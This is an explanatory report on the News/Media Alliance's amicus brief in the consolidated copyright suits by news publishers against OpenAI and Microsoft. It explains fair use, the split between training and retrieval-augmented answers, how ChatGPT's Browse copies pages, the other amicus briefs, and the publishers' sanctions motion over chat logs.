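# The News/Media Alliance brief on AI training and retrieval-augmented answers in the news publishers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

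## The lawsuits, the legal test and retrieval-augmented answers

*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of federal lawsuits in New York. In them, authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build and run AI products. The companies say the copying was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. On October 30, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of news publishers, offered the court an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party meant to help the court decide) in support of the publishers. The Alliance objects both to copying articles to train language models and to copying them when a chatbot looks them up to answer a question. The court has not yet ruled on either kind of copying.

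### Who sued whom

Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, highlights two high-profile complaints from late 2023 among the suits that began the litigation. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September over books. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27 over its journalism. OpenAI had been in talks with the paper and, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times.

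Four other news organisations sued after The New York Times. The Daily News group, which publishes the New York Daily News and seven other papers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, sued in 2024. So did The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, both nonprofits; the Center produces Mother Jones and Reveal. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag, IGN and Mashable, sued in April 2025. These four and the Times are the "news plaintiffs", whose claims are now awaiting a decision. Those claims do not include a suit that local newspapers brought in June 2026.

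US law requires publishers to register their work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and the fees add up for a website that publishes every day. The two nonprofits' lawyers explain in Loevy + Loevy's *Digital Publishers The Intercept and The Center for Investigative Reporting Fight Back* that this had kept digital-only publishers from bringing ordinary infringement claims. The nonprofits therefore sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids the intentional removal of "copyright management information" such as an author's name or a copyright notice. The present motions address both that claim and the fair use dispute.

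In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a body of federal judges, sent a dozen of the suits against OpenAI to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Multidistrict litigation (MDL) gathers related federal cases before one judge for pretrial work. Stein and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang already had six of the dozen, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. Peter Henderson of Princeton University said that having one judge means more consistent rulings but also, to the plaintiffs' disadvantage, "fewer tries from different plaintiffs to find a winning set of arguments".

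By OpenAI's count, which PPC Land (2026) reports, the news plaintiffs assert copyright in more than 10.8 million works. These include 6,030,928 Times articles dated from 1928 to 2024, over 95 percent of which appeared before OpenAI existed. OpenAI adds that the plaintiffs' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the works to training, and that there is no evidence that the remaining 4.5 million or so were copied.

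### Summary judgment

Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial. A judge may grant summary judgment when there is no genuine dispute over a material fact, meaning one that could change the outcome. A jury isn't needed if the parties agree on what happened and disagree only about how the law applies.

Some fair use questions suit this procedure better than others. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained on a huge collection of web pages and that some contained news articles. Whether such a use has a new purpose in the legal sense is largely a question for a judge. But the two sides' economists disagree about whether ChatGPT takes any readers from publishers, and if Stein finds that disagreement both real and important, a jury will have to settle it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over software code, the Supreme Court divided the questions in roughly this way, with juries resolving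 contested facts and judges deciding whether the use is fair.

When both sides file such motions, Stein can grant one, deny both, or decide some claims and send the rest to trial. With that in mind, the Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles that closely match copies the defendants hold. At least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share an unbroken run of 16 words. Articles that don't meet both conditions would go to a jury.

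### The four factors

Copyright protects a work's expression, including its wording, selection and arrangement, but not the facts it reports. Someone who copies protected expression without permission can avoid liability by showing fair use, which courts judge using the four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act.

Suppose a county newspaper spends three months investigating contaminated wells and publishes a 1,500-word article. A media critic quotes two sentences of it to dispute the reporter's method. A rival website posts the whole article next to its own advertisements.

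1. Purpose and character of the use. The critic uses the sentences for something the newspaper did not, and courts call a use with a further purpose or different character "transformative". The rival gives the same readers the same article. Its use is also plainly commercial, which counts against it.
2. Nature of the copyrighted work. Factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction. This helps the critic and the rival equally, and seldom decides a case.
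3. Amount used. Two sentences against all 1,500 words.
4. Effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Nobody cancels a subscription because a critic quoted two sentences. The rival's readers have no reason left to visit the newspaper.

The critic would easily win a fair use case, while the rival would easily lose. Courts weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting how many favor each side, and they can consider factors beyond those listed. OpenAI and Microsoft are difficult to place because they resemble both the critic and the rival. The publishers say the companies copied whole articles, as the rival did. But ChatGPT users normally see newly written text, which OpenAI argues conveys the facts in the articles without copying their expression.

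The burden of proof also matters, because the side that carries it loses if there is too little evidence. Fair use is a defence, and the news plaintiffs argue that OpenAI and Microsoft must therefore show that their copying did no market harm. OpenAI replies that the publishers have no data analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced their traffic.

The parties also disagree about which earlier decisions should guide the court. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. OpenAI relies on both rulings. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports the Times's response that a New York court should start from the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The Times is right about the hierarchy of courts,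 since Stein must follow those two and can give the California rulings as much weight as their reasoning deserves. But the binding cases do not necessarily favour the publishers. OpenAI builds much of its own argument on *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 Second Circuit decision that allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool.

### Answers from training and answers from retrieved pages

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the company used a filtered version of the billions of web pages collected by the nonprofit Common Crawl, along with datasets of its own. During pretraining, software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this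 an enormous number of times. Afterwards the model answers from those numbers alone, without opening any article. For example, it can answer that the Giants won the pennant in 1951 because training on many texts about baseball left that fact recoverable. Its training text ends at a point called the "knowledge cutoff", so it has no information about later events. Occasionally a model also reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, which the parties call regurgitation.

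Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around the cutoff by fetching outside text when someone asks a question. If a user asks what the school board decided last night, the system searches the web, takes text from pages that look relevant, such as the local paper's report, and adds it to the model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer based on that text, usually with links. The publishers and Microsoft call feeding retrieved text to a model "grounding". OpenAI added the function to ChatGPT in early 2023 and calls it Browse in this case, though it has also been called "Browse with Bing" and "ChatGPT Search". Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, works similarly, using the company's search engine, Bing.

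For a copyright court, training and retrieval are separate acts of copying. Training copies are made before any user asks a question, and users never see them. A retrieval copy is made to answer a particular request, and its source may be an article published an hour earlier that is still earning its publisher money. A judge could therefore find that one is fair use and the other is not. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, recommends that distinction. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the foundation's view that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, while fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not.

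OpenAI defends both training and grounding but insists on treating them separately. In its October filing, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it complains that the publishers blame pretraining for what Browse does. The publishers say that training and grounding serve the same purpose as the articles themselves, which is to deliver news to readers. The parties also disagree about how to describe a trained model. At a technology tutorial for Stein in June 2025, OpenAI's lawyers said that models do not store data and instead internalise statistical relationships, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Copyright Plaintiffs Demo AI Technology for NY Judge* (2025). The plaintiffs emphasised how much the models depend on their high-quality work and how far they could replace it.

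### From the first rulings to the present

Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims in the spring of 2025 but let the core of its suit go forward. Discovery, the stage in which the parties hand over evidence, then took more than a year. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations so that experts could check how often the chatbot reproduces articles. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, lost and complied. In July 2026 the Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court for sanctions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Stein dismissed further claims by the Times and Ziff Davis in August, but the fair use question remained undecided.

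Days before the main filings, the US Department of Justice submitted a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case it is not a party to. The department urged Stein to hold that training is fair use. The law professor Matthew Sag notes that it reached this position by separating training from any infringing output a model might later produce, so its support for OpenAI is strongest on training.

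On September 4, 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment, and the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs did the same in the books half of the litigation. The requests in the news cases do not mirror one another:

- OpenAI wants rulings that pretraining was fair use, that Browse was fair use or at least had an implied licence (permission inferred from the publishers' conduct), and that the DMCA claim fails.
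- Microsoft wants judgment on every claim that the Times and the Daily News group have brought against it.
- The publishers want the court to find the companies liable for copying at five stages: acquiring the articles, training on them, grounding answers in them, the answers themselves, and a fifth that the public version of their motion blacks out. They also want statutory damages, the sums the law sets without proof of loss, to run per article and not per newspaper issue.

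For the last request, the statutory minimum is ordinarily $750 a work, so 6.3 million articles would come to about $4.7 billion before any increase. OpenAI disputes the ownership or registration of millions of the articles, and the minimum total would be lower if those challenges succeed.

The publishers' motion seeks a ruling on their grounding and output claims against Microsoft only. They say the same claims against OpenAI are not ripe until the court resolves a pending sanctions motion. OpenAI has meanwhile asked for a ruling in its own favour on Browse. The publishers can defeat that request and take the issue to trial, but they have not yet asked for a ruling in their favour on ChatGPT's retrieval.

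Each side filed its opposition on October 23. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages. The publishers' ran to 76 and contested fair use for both training and RAG, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Between October 28 and 30, dozens of groups and individuals, including the News/Media Alliance, asked permission to file amicus briefs, and Stein approved 56 briefs on November 6. Publishers, record companies and Hollywood unions mostly supported the plaintiffs, while technology associations, library groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, supported OpenAI and Microsoft.

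The schedule has slipped more than once. In March 2026 Stein moved the deadline for replies, the last round of briefs, from October 16 to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Replies in the books half continued until November 23, when Microsoft filed, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). The next day the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that briefing in that half was complete and that the court would next schedule a hearing. OpenAI and Microsoft have both asked for oral argument in the news cases as well. As of early December 2026, no hearing date or fair use ruling had been made public in either half. Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether the Times case, or key parts of it, should go to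 trial in 2027.

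## What the News/Media Alliance brief argues and what weight it can carry

The News/Media Alliance filed its brief on October 30, the last day for amicus filings. It argues that neither training on journalism without permission nor using it to supply answers in real time is fair use. The National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and ProPublica cosigned. This account relies on the Alliance's announcement, published in Editor and Publisher as *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*, and on press reports and the parties' filings, not on the brief itself. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Alliance and other journalism groups stressed the industry's financial survival.

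### The four signatories and their interests

The Alliance represents more than 2,200 publishers, from the largest newspaper and magazine companies to papers that cover a single neighbourhood. Its members earn money from subscriptions, advertising and, increasingly, selling access to AI companies. In a brief in another case, the News/Media Alliance (2025) counted over 100 licences between copyright holders and AI developers. It cited press reports that an Amazon deal was worth at least $20 million a year to The New York Times and that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth over $250 million. The Alliance also has a licensing partnership with ProRata, a company whose AI search engine runs on licensed content.

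The Alliance knows this market well and has a financial stake in it. If Stein holds that both uses are fair, an AI company would still have reasons to pay for a paywalled archive or a reliable data feed, but much less reason to pay for articles that anyone can open in a browser.

The National Newspaper Association represents community newspapers, many of them small weeklies. Few could negotiate with OpenAI alone and fewer could afford to sue it, though some local publishers have sued. In Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, local newspaper companies describe themselves as generally independent and often family-owned, and call the AI boom a potential "death knell for local journalism". A ruling that AI companies need permission to use articles would let community papers sell licenses, but it would not guarantee that AI companies would buy them for local coverage such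 as reports on county zoning boards.

Press photographers have a less direct interest. The summary judgment motions concern articles, so a win for the publishers would bring photographers no damages. But many freelancers own the copyright in their pictures, and other courts could apply the same reasoning to companies that train image generators on those pictures.

ProPublica, a nonprofit that does investigative reporting, differs from the others. It charges readers nothing, relies mainly on donations, and lets other outlets republish most of its articles for free if they credit it and don't change the text. Since it has no subscriptions to lose, its main interest is more likely to be in keeping those conditions, because a chatbot's paraphrase changes the text and may leave readers with no reason to visit the site where ProPublica asks for donations. The plaintiffs include two nonprofits in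 a similar position, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

The four signatories can gain a precedent from this case but cannot collect anything. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Other trial judges would not have to follow it, but publishers and AI companies would negotiate with it in mind.

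### How the Alliance's argument about retrieval developed

The Alliance has argued against unlicensed AI since 2023. Its earlier papers show how it reasons about retrieval, but the October 2026 brief might not repeat their details.

The News/Media Alliance's argument began with a white paper on October 31, 2023, whose title describes copying to "train and fuel" generative AI as infringement and not fair use. As the Alliance later restated the argument, developers copy articles to extract their expression, the resulting models embody or reproduce those copies, and the developers then sell products whose answers substitute for the articles. An analysis the Alliance commissioned for the paper found that training relied heavily on journalistic and creative material and that AI outputs repeated passages from articles word for word.

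Six months later, on April 29, 2024, Alliance representatives met officials of the US Copyright Office. The News/Media Alliance's *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Docket No. 2023-6* (2024) has an appendix on RAG, in which the Alliance said that retrieval "can and should be analyzed individually", apart from training. (The Copyright Office drew a similar distinction in a report the following year.) The Alliance argued that when a system fetches an article to answer a question, it takes specific expression from a specific publisher's site, in close to real time, and builds a tailored answer from it. It also argued that copying for a competing service usually infringes, whether a person or a language model delivers the result. The Alliance compared many uses of RAG to "Rube Goldberg machines", absurdly complicated ways of doing a simple task, in this case taking someone else's news.

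The Alliance cited as precedent two services that lost fair use disputes in New York. Meltwater sent its subscribers excerpts from Associated Press stories, and TVEyes let its clients search for and watch clips of television broadcasts. The Alliance contrasted both with *Authors Guild v. Google*, the book-scanning decision OpenAI relies on. In its reading, Google won because its search tool gave researchers "guideposts" to books and strictly limited what it displayed. A chatbot that answers a user's question, by contrast, leaves the user little reason to visit the source.

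The comparison with a human copyist is the strongest part of the argument, because it stops a defendant from winning merely by pointing out that the machine is new. But a person who reads five articles about a school board and writes their own summary of the facts does not infringe, and OpenAI likens ChatGPT to that person. The Alliance can answer that the system has to copy the articles before it can summarise them, whereas a human reader need not. The case would then depend on whether that intermediate copy is fair use, which the analogy alone can't establish.

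The appendix also had screenshots of chatbot answers from April 2024, but they prove less than the Alliance wanted. Its examples of retrieval came from Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI, while ChatGPT's answer was produced without retrieval. In one exchange, Copilot recommended places for brunch in Washington. The Alliance complained that Copilot had not linked to the restaurant site Eater, and that only two of the restaurants were in Eater's guide to essential brunches. If so, Copilot misreported Eater's choices, which could hurt Eater's reputation but is poor evidence that Copilot copied its guide. A Perplexity answer that drew on a paywalled Wall Street Journal article is closer to the harm the Alliance describes.

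The appendix also included a trade press forecast that Google's AI answers might cut publishers' search traffic by up to 60 percent and cost them as much as $2 billion a year in advertising. These figures were predictions about one Google product, not measured losses, and had nothing to do with OpenAI.

The News/Media Alliance began to describe retrieval as a market in 2025. On May 9 it filed an amicus brief on remedies for Google's search monopoly in the government's antitrust case. The Alliance said that other search engines and AI companies must negotiate with publishers for the material they need for RAG, while Google's monopoly let it avoid doing so. This helps the publishers in the OpenAI case if companies do pay for retrieval. But OpenAI and Microsoft dispute that companies must pay, and a company may sign a licence for easier access or to avoid a lawsuit without conceding that the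 law requires one.

The Alliance returned to the subject that November in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had copied more than 2,000 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw research service, to develop a rival tool. A trial judge rejected its fair use defence, and Ross appealed. The appeal did not concern fetching news articles, but the Alliance told the court that RAG "magnified" its members' concerns. It described RAG as a way around the knowledge cutoff that copies current reporting from publishers' websites and delivers it to the AI company's own users. It warned that calling this fair use would destroy a fast-growing market in licences.

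In the same brief, the Alliance conceded that "anyone is free to write an original account of the facts". It objected to the use of publishers' expression to compete with them, relying on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision against a use that shared the original's commercial purpose. A court that accepts this argument in the present case would still have to find that the companies took expression, and not only facts.

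The Alliance's last brief before October 2026 concerned books. It filed the brief in August with the Association of American Publishers and a trade body for scientific publishers in the *Mosaic* litigation in California, where authors are suing over the training of language models. According to the Alliance's summary, the three groups argued that there is no compelling justification for using expressive works to generate more expressive works, that unlicensed training harms publishers' markets, and that licensing is expanding. The summary does not mention retrieval. In the news cases, copying for both training and retrieval is in dispute, so the Alliance could address the two together.

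### The limits of an amicus brief

An amicus takes part only with the judge's permission. AAP, N/MA and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in the *Mosaic* case, acknowledges that a trial court has "broad discretion" over whether to admit such a brief. Admitting the brief does not mean that the judge finds it persuasive, and he need not discuss it in his ruling.

Only the parties decide what the court is asked to rule on, which limits the Alliance's argument about real-time answers in particular. The news plaintiffs have so far sought judgment on grounding only against Microsoft. If Stein accepted everything the Alliance says about retrieval, he would therefore most naturally deny OpenAI's motion on Browse, not rule against the company. The Alliance also can't ask him to compensate photographers or weekly newspapers that are not plaintiffs.

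An amicus also cannot settle a disputed fact. Stein has to decide the motions on the record, meaning the documents, testimony and expert reports that the parties gathered and had a chance to challenge. If a publisher outside the case told him that its traffic halved after ChatGPT gained web search, that account could not resolve a dispute about lost readers, because OpenAI would have had no chance to question the publisher's executives or check whether a change at Google caused the fall.

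An amicus brief can also give the court general context. Under the fourth fair use factor, the court considers what would happen to the market if everyone did what the defendant did. To judge that, it needs to know how newspapers pay for reporting and how publishers of different sizes license their work, including publishers who never sued. The five news plaintiffs can describe their own businesses, but a trade association with 2,200 members can describe the industry, and a group of small papers can explain why a remedy that suits the Times may not suit them. An amicus can also make a legal argument that the parties had little room for, or propose a narrower ruling than either side wants.

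In September the news plaintiffs asked Stein to give the Justice Department's statement no weight because, they said, it ignored the case record and the Copyright Office, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). It is fair to apply the same standard to their ally, the Alliance. Its description of the market can help Stein see why the plaintiffs' evidence matters where the two match, but any part that evidence in the record doesn't support is the opinion of an organisation whose members hope to be paid.

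### The other briefs

Stein has many briefs to consider besides the Alliance's. He admitted 56, probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. By comparison, when authors sued Meta over AI training in *Kadrey v. Meta*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Alliance, American Publishers Assn. file amicus briefs v. Meta* (2025) counted four amici for the authors and two for the company. Of the 56 briefs before Stein, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither side. Kang takes this breakdown from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Both Chamber of Progress and Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, filed briefs supporting the defendants.

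Other reports give a total of 52 briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. Albanese published on November 3, when the would-be amici were still waiting for permission. The figure of 56 comes from Stein's order three days later. The later tally has three more briefs for the plaintiffs and one more for the defendants. Counting organisations instead of briefs would give a much larger number, since many briefs have several signatories. For instance, Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance and ProPublica separately, but both entries lead to the same document.

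The division into sides is rough too. Sag counts as neutral, but *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that the purpose of training "strongly favors fair use". The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, said they advocated no outcome, but they argued that licences for AI training are workable. Hendrix judges that this argument favours the plaintiffs, and Fischer reports their brief as support for the Times.

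Both sides have supporters with money at stake. The plaintiffs' supporters include record companies, talent agencies and two further groups of local news organisations, led by America's Newspapers and Rebuild Local News. The defendants' supporters include Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI, and the image generator Midjourney, which is fighting its own copyright suits. The library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have less to gain financially. They are concerned that a narrow reading of fair use would also restrict research and other lawful copying.

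On October 30, the day the Alliance filed, OpenAI publicized its support in a post called "Fair use benefits everyone", which excerpted 20 filings and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". As Rijo points out, the post did not give the total number of briefs or mention any that backed the publishers, and it left out the Wikimedia Foundation's. It included Sag's, although Sag had filed in support of neither party.

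The last of the 20 excerpts came from the US government's statement of interest, which is not an amicus brief. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* notes that the statement supports fair use only for training. OpenAI can therefore cite it against the Alliance's argument about training, but it helps OpenAI much less on retrieval-augmented answers that draw on that morning's news.

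## Which copies are in dispute when a chatbot answers from the news

A court has to judge fair use for a particular act of copying, based on what the copy was for, so it can't rule on ChatGPT as a whole. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, for example, the Supreme Court considered only the foundation's licensing of a Warhol portrait to a magazine. It took no position on whether Warhol could lawfully make the portrait or a museum could display it. Training and retrieval therefore need separate rulings. Answering a single question from the web can also require several copies, some made by OpenAI and others by Microsoft, and a judge could treat those copies differently.

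### One question through Browse

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes a real ChatGPT exchange from September 26, 2024. A user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Forecasters had named the storm only two days earlier, so the model could not have learned the answer in training. The steps below follow OpenAI's description of Browse, with some of the middle steps taken from PPC Land's summary.

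1. Query. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a web search and adds context. In OpenAI's illustration, "when does MoMA open today" becomes a search for the New York museum's hours on a specific date. The Helene question might become "Hurricane Helene expected landfall time September 26, 2024". This step copies nothing from a publisher.
2. Search results. ChatGPT sends the query to Bing, which returns links and a short snippet of text from each page. OpenAI now has a copy of the snippets. Bing can supply them because Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, has already copied the pages into Bing's index.
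3. Selection. The model uses the snippets to choose which pages to open. It makes no new copy of an article.
4. Fetching. ChatGPT requests the chosen pages from the publishers' websites, which send back their content. If one of them is a Times article about the storm, OpenAI receives the text of the article. This is the largest copy that OpenAI makes in the sequence.
5. Excerpts. Browse extracts a limited passage of "relevant information" from each page and passes it to the model. The user doesn't see these excerpts.
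6. Answer. The model combines the facts from several excerpts into a reply with links to the sources. The reply copies an article only if it reproduces some of the article's protected expression. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear.

OpenAI describes much of this in the past tense and added its own crawler for Browse in 2024, so ChatGPT may not work exactly this way today.

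The hurricane example also favors OpenAI. A landfall forecast is a plain fact that the National Hurricane Center publishes for free, and few readers need a reporter's prose to understand it. If the user had asked what a newspaper's investigation of a local hospital found, ChatGPT would have gone through the same six steps, but the excerpts and the answer would have depended much more on one publisher's work.

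It matters who makes each copy, because in the Second Circuit a direct infringer is someone whose own deliberate conduct causes the copy. Microsoft relies on that rule in the books half of the litigation, where its *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Microsoft is not directly responsible for pirated books because OpenAI alone downloaded them. By the same reasoning, the page in Bing's index is Microsoft's copy and the fetched page is OpenAI's. The snippet is harder to assign, since Bing selects and sends it but OpenAI requests and receives it.

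An AI company might also argue that the user made the copy of the fetched page. The argument would rest on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 decision which held that a cable company's customers made the recordings they ordered from its remote video recorder. But those customers chose the programme they wanted to record, whereas ChatGPT chose which articles to fetch for the person asking about Helene.

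### The publishers' five stages

The publishers' motion divides the copying into five stages. One of these, grounding, would cover the snippets, the fetched pages and the excerpts, which make up most of the Browse sequence. The finished answer counts as an output. In their complaints, the publishers object to outputs including close summaries of articles and word-for-word passages.

Acquisition and training happen long before anyone asks a chatbot about a hurricane. PPC Land's account of the motion lists the datasets involved. OpenAI built a collection of web pages called WebText for GPT-2, an early model, and expanded it for GPT-3. From GPT-3 onwards it also used Common Crawl. It separately obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007 from the Linguistic Data Consortium, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial language education, research and technology development.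 The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the companies gave Times articles "particular emphasis" when they built their models.

The companies have good reason to resist such a fine division. If each stage is judged separately, they have to justify every copy, and a good reason for training wouldn't necessarily excuse the way they got the articles. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had put in a permanent library. The company later settled for $1.5 billion.

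Microsoft argues for grouping the copies by their final purpose. It notes that in *Authors Guild v. Google* the Second Circuit considered scanning, indexing and storing books together because all three served one search tool. It also cites *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge assessed the downloading of pirated books in light of the training that followed. On this view, the Linguistic Data Consortium's corpus would be part of the training question, and OpenAI could win on both at once.

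Even this method would probably separate retrieval from training, because OpenAI trains a model to handle language in general but fetches an article about Helene to answer a question about Helene.

### Copilot and the Bing index

Microsoft's Copilot can answer in fewer steps because Microsoft owns the search engine, Bing. In its books brief, Microsoft explains that a web search engine must continuously copy the full text of web pages into an index so that it can retrieve them quickly. Bots build Bing's index by crawling the web without targeting any type of content. When someone asks Copilot about a hurricane, Microsoft can search this index and feed text from the matching pages to the language model, which bases its answer on that text.

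Microsoft therefore has a full copy of the article before the user asks anything, whereas OpenAI's Browse fetches the page afterwards. Microsoft can say that it copied the article to run a search engine, and it cites a leading copyright treatise for the view that copying whole websites into a search index is fair use. OpenAI lacks this argument because it fetches a page only to write an answer.

The publishers don't need to attack search engines to answer this, and doing so would be unwise, since search sends them readers. They can limit their objection to what Copilot does with the stored text. Their motion, as quoted in MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), quotes Microsoft's own lead counsel as saying that chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" and do not just give links. Microsoft presents the same difference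 as progress. Its filing, as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026), says the publishers "evidently prefer traditional search engines" because they built their business around search results. Microsoft adds that they could have opted out of grounding, which raises the separate question of consent. The two sides therefore largely agree about how Copilot differs from a page of links, but disagree about whether that difference should matter under copyright law.

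Microsoft also gave OpenAI parts of the Bing index. According to Microsoft's brief in the book authors' case, OpenAI asked for them and tested the early portions to see whether web data would improve its models. Microsoft calls the evidence inconclusive on whether the transfers included the book authors' works. It says the authors' expert identified at most eight of them in an earlier transfer and 24 in a later one. News articles are more likely than novels to appear in a web index, because publishers post them on the open web.

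A single article in the index could therefore have had three uses: Bing could link to it, Copilot could base an answer on it, and OpenAI could test or train a model on it. Microsoft argues that the transfer to OpenAI was a step in training and that Stein should judge it as training. But if the later use determines the purpose, the same should be true when Copilot bases an answer on the article. Microsoft would then have to defend that use as a chatbot's, and could not rely only on search indexes being lawful.

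### What the 96 percent figure would remove

The publishers count many of the snippets that Bing sends to ChatGPT as infringing copies. In a footnote to its brief, OpenAI says that snippets alone account for over 96 percent of the instances in which the publishers allege that Browse copied their work. In those instances, OpenAI received a search result from Bing, used the snippet to judge its relevance, and never requested the page from the publisher's website. In the Helene example, a Times article would fall into this group if it appeared in the search results but ChatGPT didn't open it.

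If Stein decides that receiving snippets is lawful, those instances drop out of the case. He might do so because a snippet is too short to contain much protected expression, or because the Second Circuit tolerated snippets in *Authors Guild v. Google*. The publishers could reply that a snippet sometimes does more than help ChatGPT choose a page, since one sentence from a breaking story may give the time a storm will arrive. But that reply is open to OpenAI's main point, that nobody owns facts such as the landfall time.

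That would leave the 4 percent or less of instances in which ChatGPT went on to request the article. These are the publishers' best instances, because OpenAI requested the page itself and could extract passages from it. Their number matters more than their share of the total, but the footnote gives only the share.

The percentage also makes retrieval look rarer than it may be, because it counts alleged copies, not answers. Any search produces many more links than a chatbot opens. Suppose 100 questions bring up 1,000 links to the plaintiffs' articles and ChatGPT opens 40 of them. Snippets would make up 96 percent of the alleged copies, yet as many as 40 of the 100 answers could draw on a plaintiff's article.

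Courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, however many times the defendant copied it, so removing 96 percent of the instances would not remove 96 percent of the damages. An article that appeared as a snippet in 500 searches and that ChatGPT fetched once would still count as one work. OpenAI's potential liability would fall only to the extent that some articles appeared as snippets and ChatGPT never fetched them.

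The figure is not relevant to training or to Copilot. Microsoft has the full text of the articles in its index, so the distinction between a snippet and a fetched page doesn't help Microsoft in the same way.

### The sanctions motion against OpenAI

The best evidence of what Browse copied is in OpenAI's records of ChatGPT conversations, and the publishers accuse the company of hiding some of those records and destroying others. On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court for sanctions. The motion was still undecided when they sought summary judgment in September, so they left ChatGPT's grounding and outputs out of that request.

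According to the publishers, OpenAI told them and the court for two years that it had no practical way to search its training data or chat logs for their articles. In April 2026 they questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five sworn declarations, for a second time. They say his testimony revealed that OpenAI already had search tools and a collection of 78 million anonymised conversations from an internal project called Giraffe. Most of the testimony is blacked out in the public filing, so it is hard to tell how closely those tools matched what the publishers had requested. OpenAI had told them in early 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that fitted their request.

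The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They say some of the deletions came after Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve its logs. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds because it covered chats that users had chosen to delete.

The missing logs matter most for retrieval. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million as a first step. They say OpenAI then replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". In their view, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web.

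Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chat logs, all from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitation. The publishers describe two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that add up to the same number, and say that neither contains retrieval data. Their main evidence on Browse is therefore the sample of 20 million logs, along with a smaller production from May 2026.

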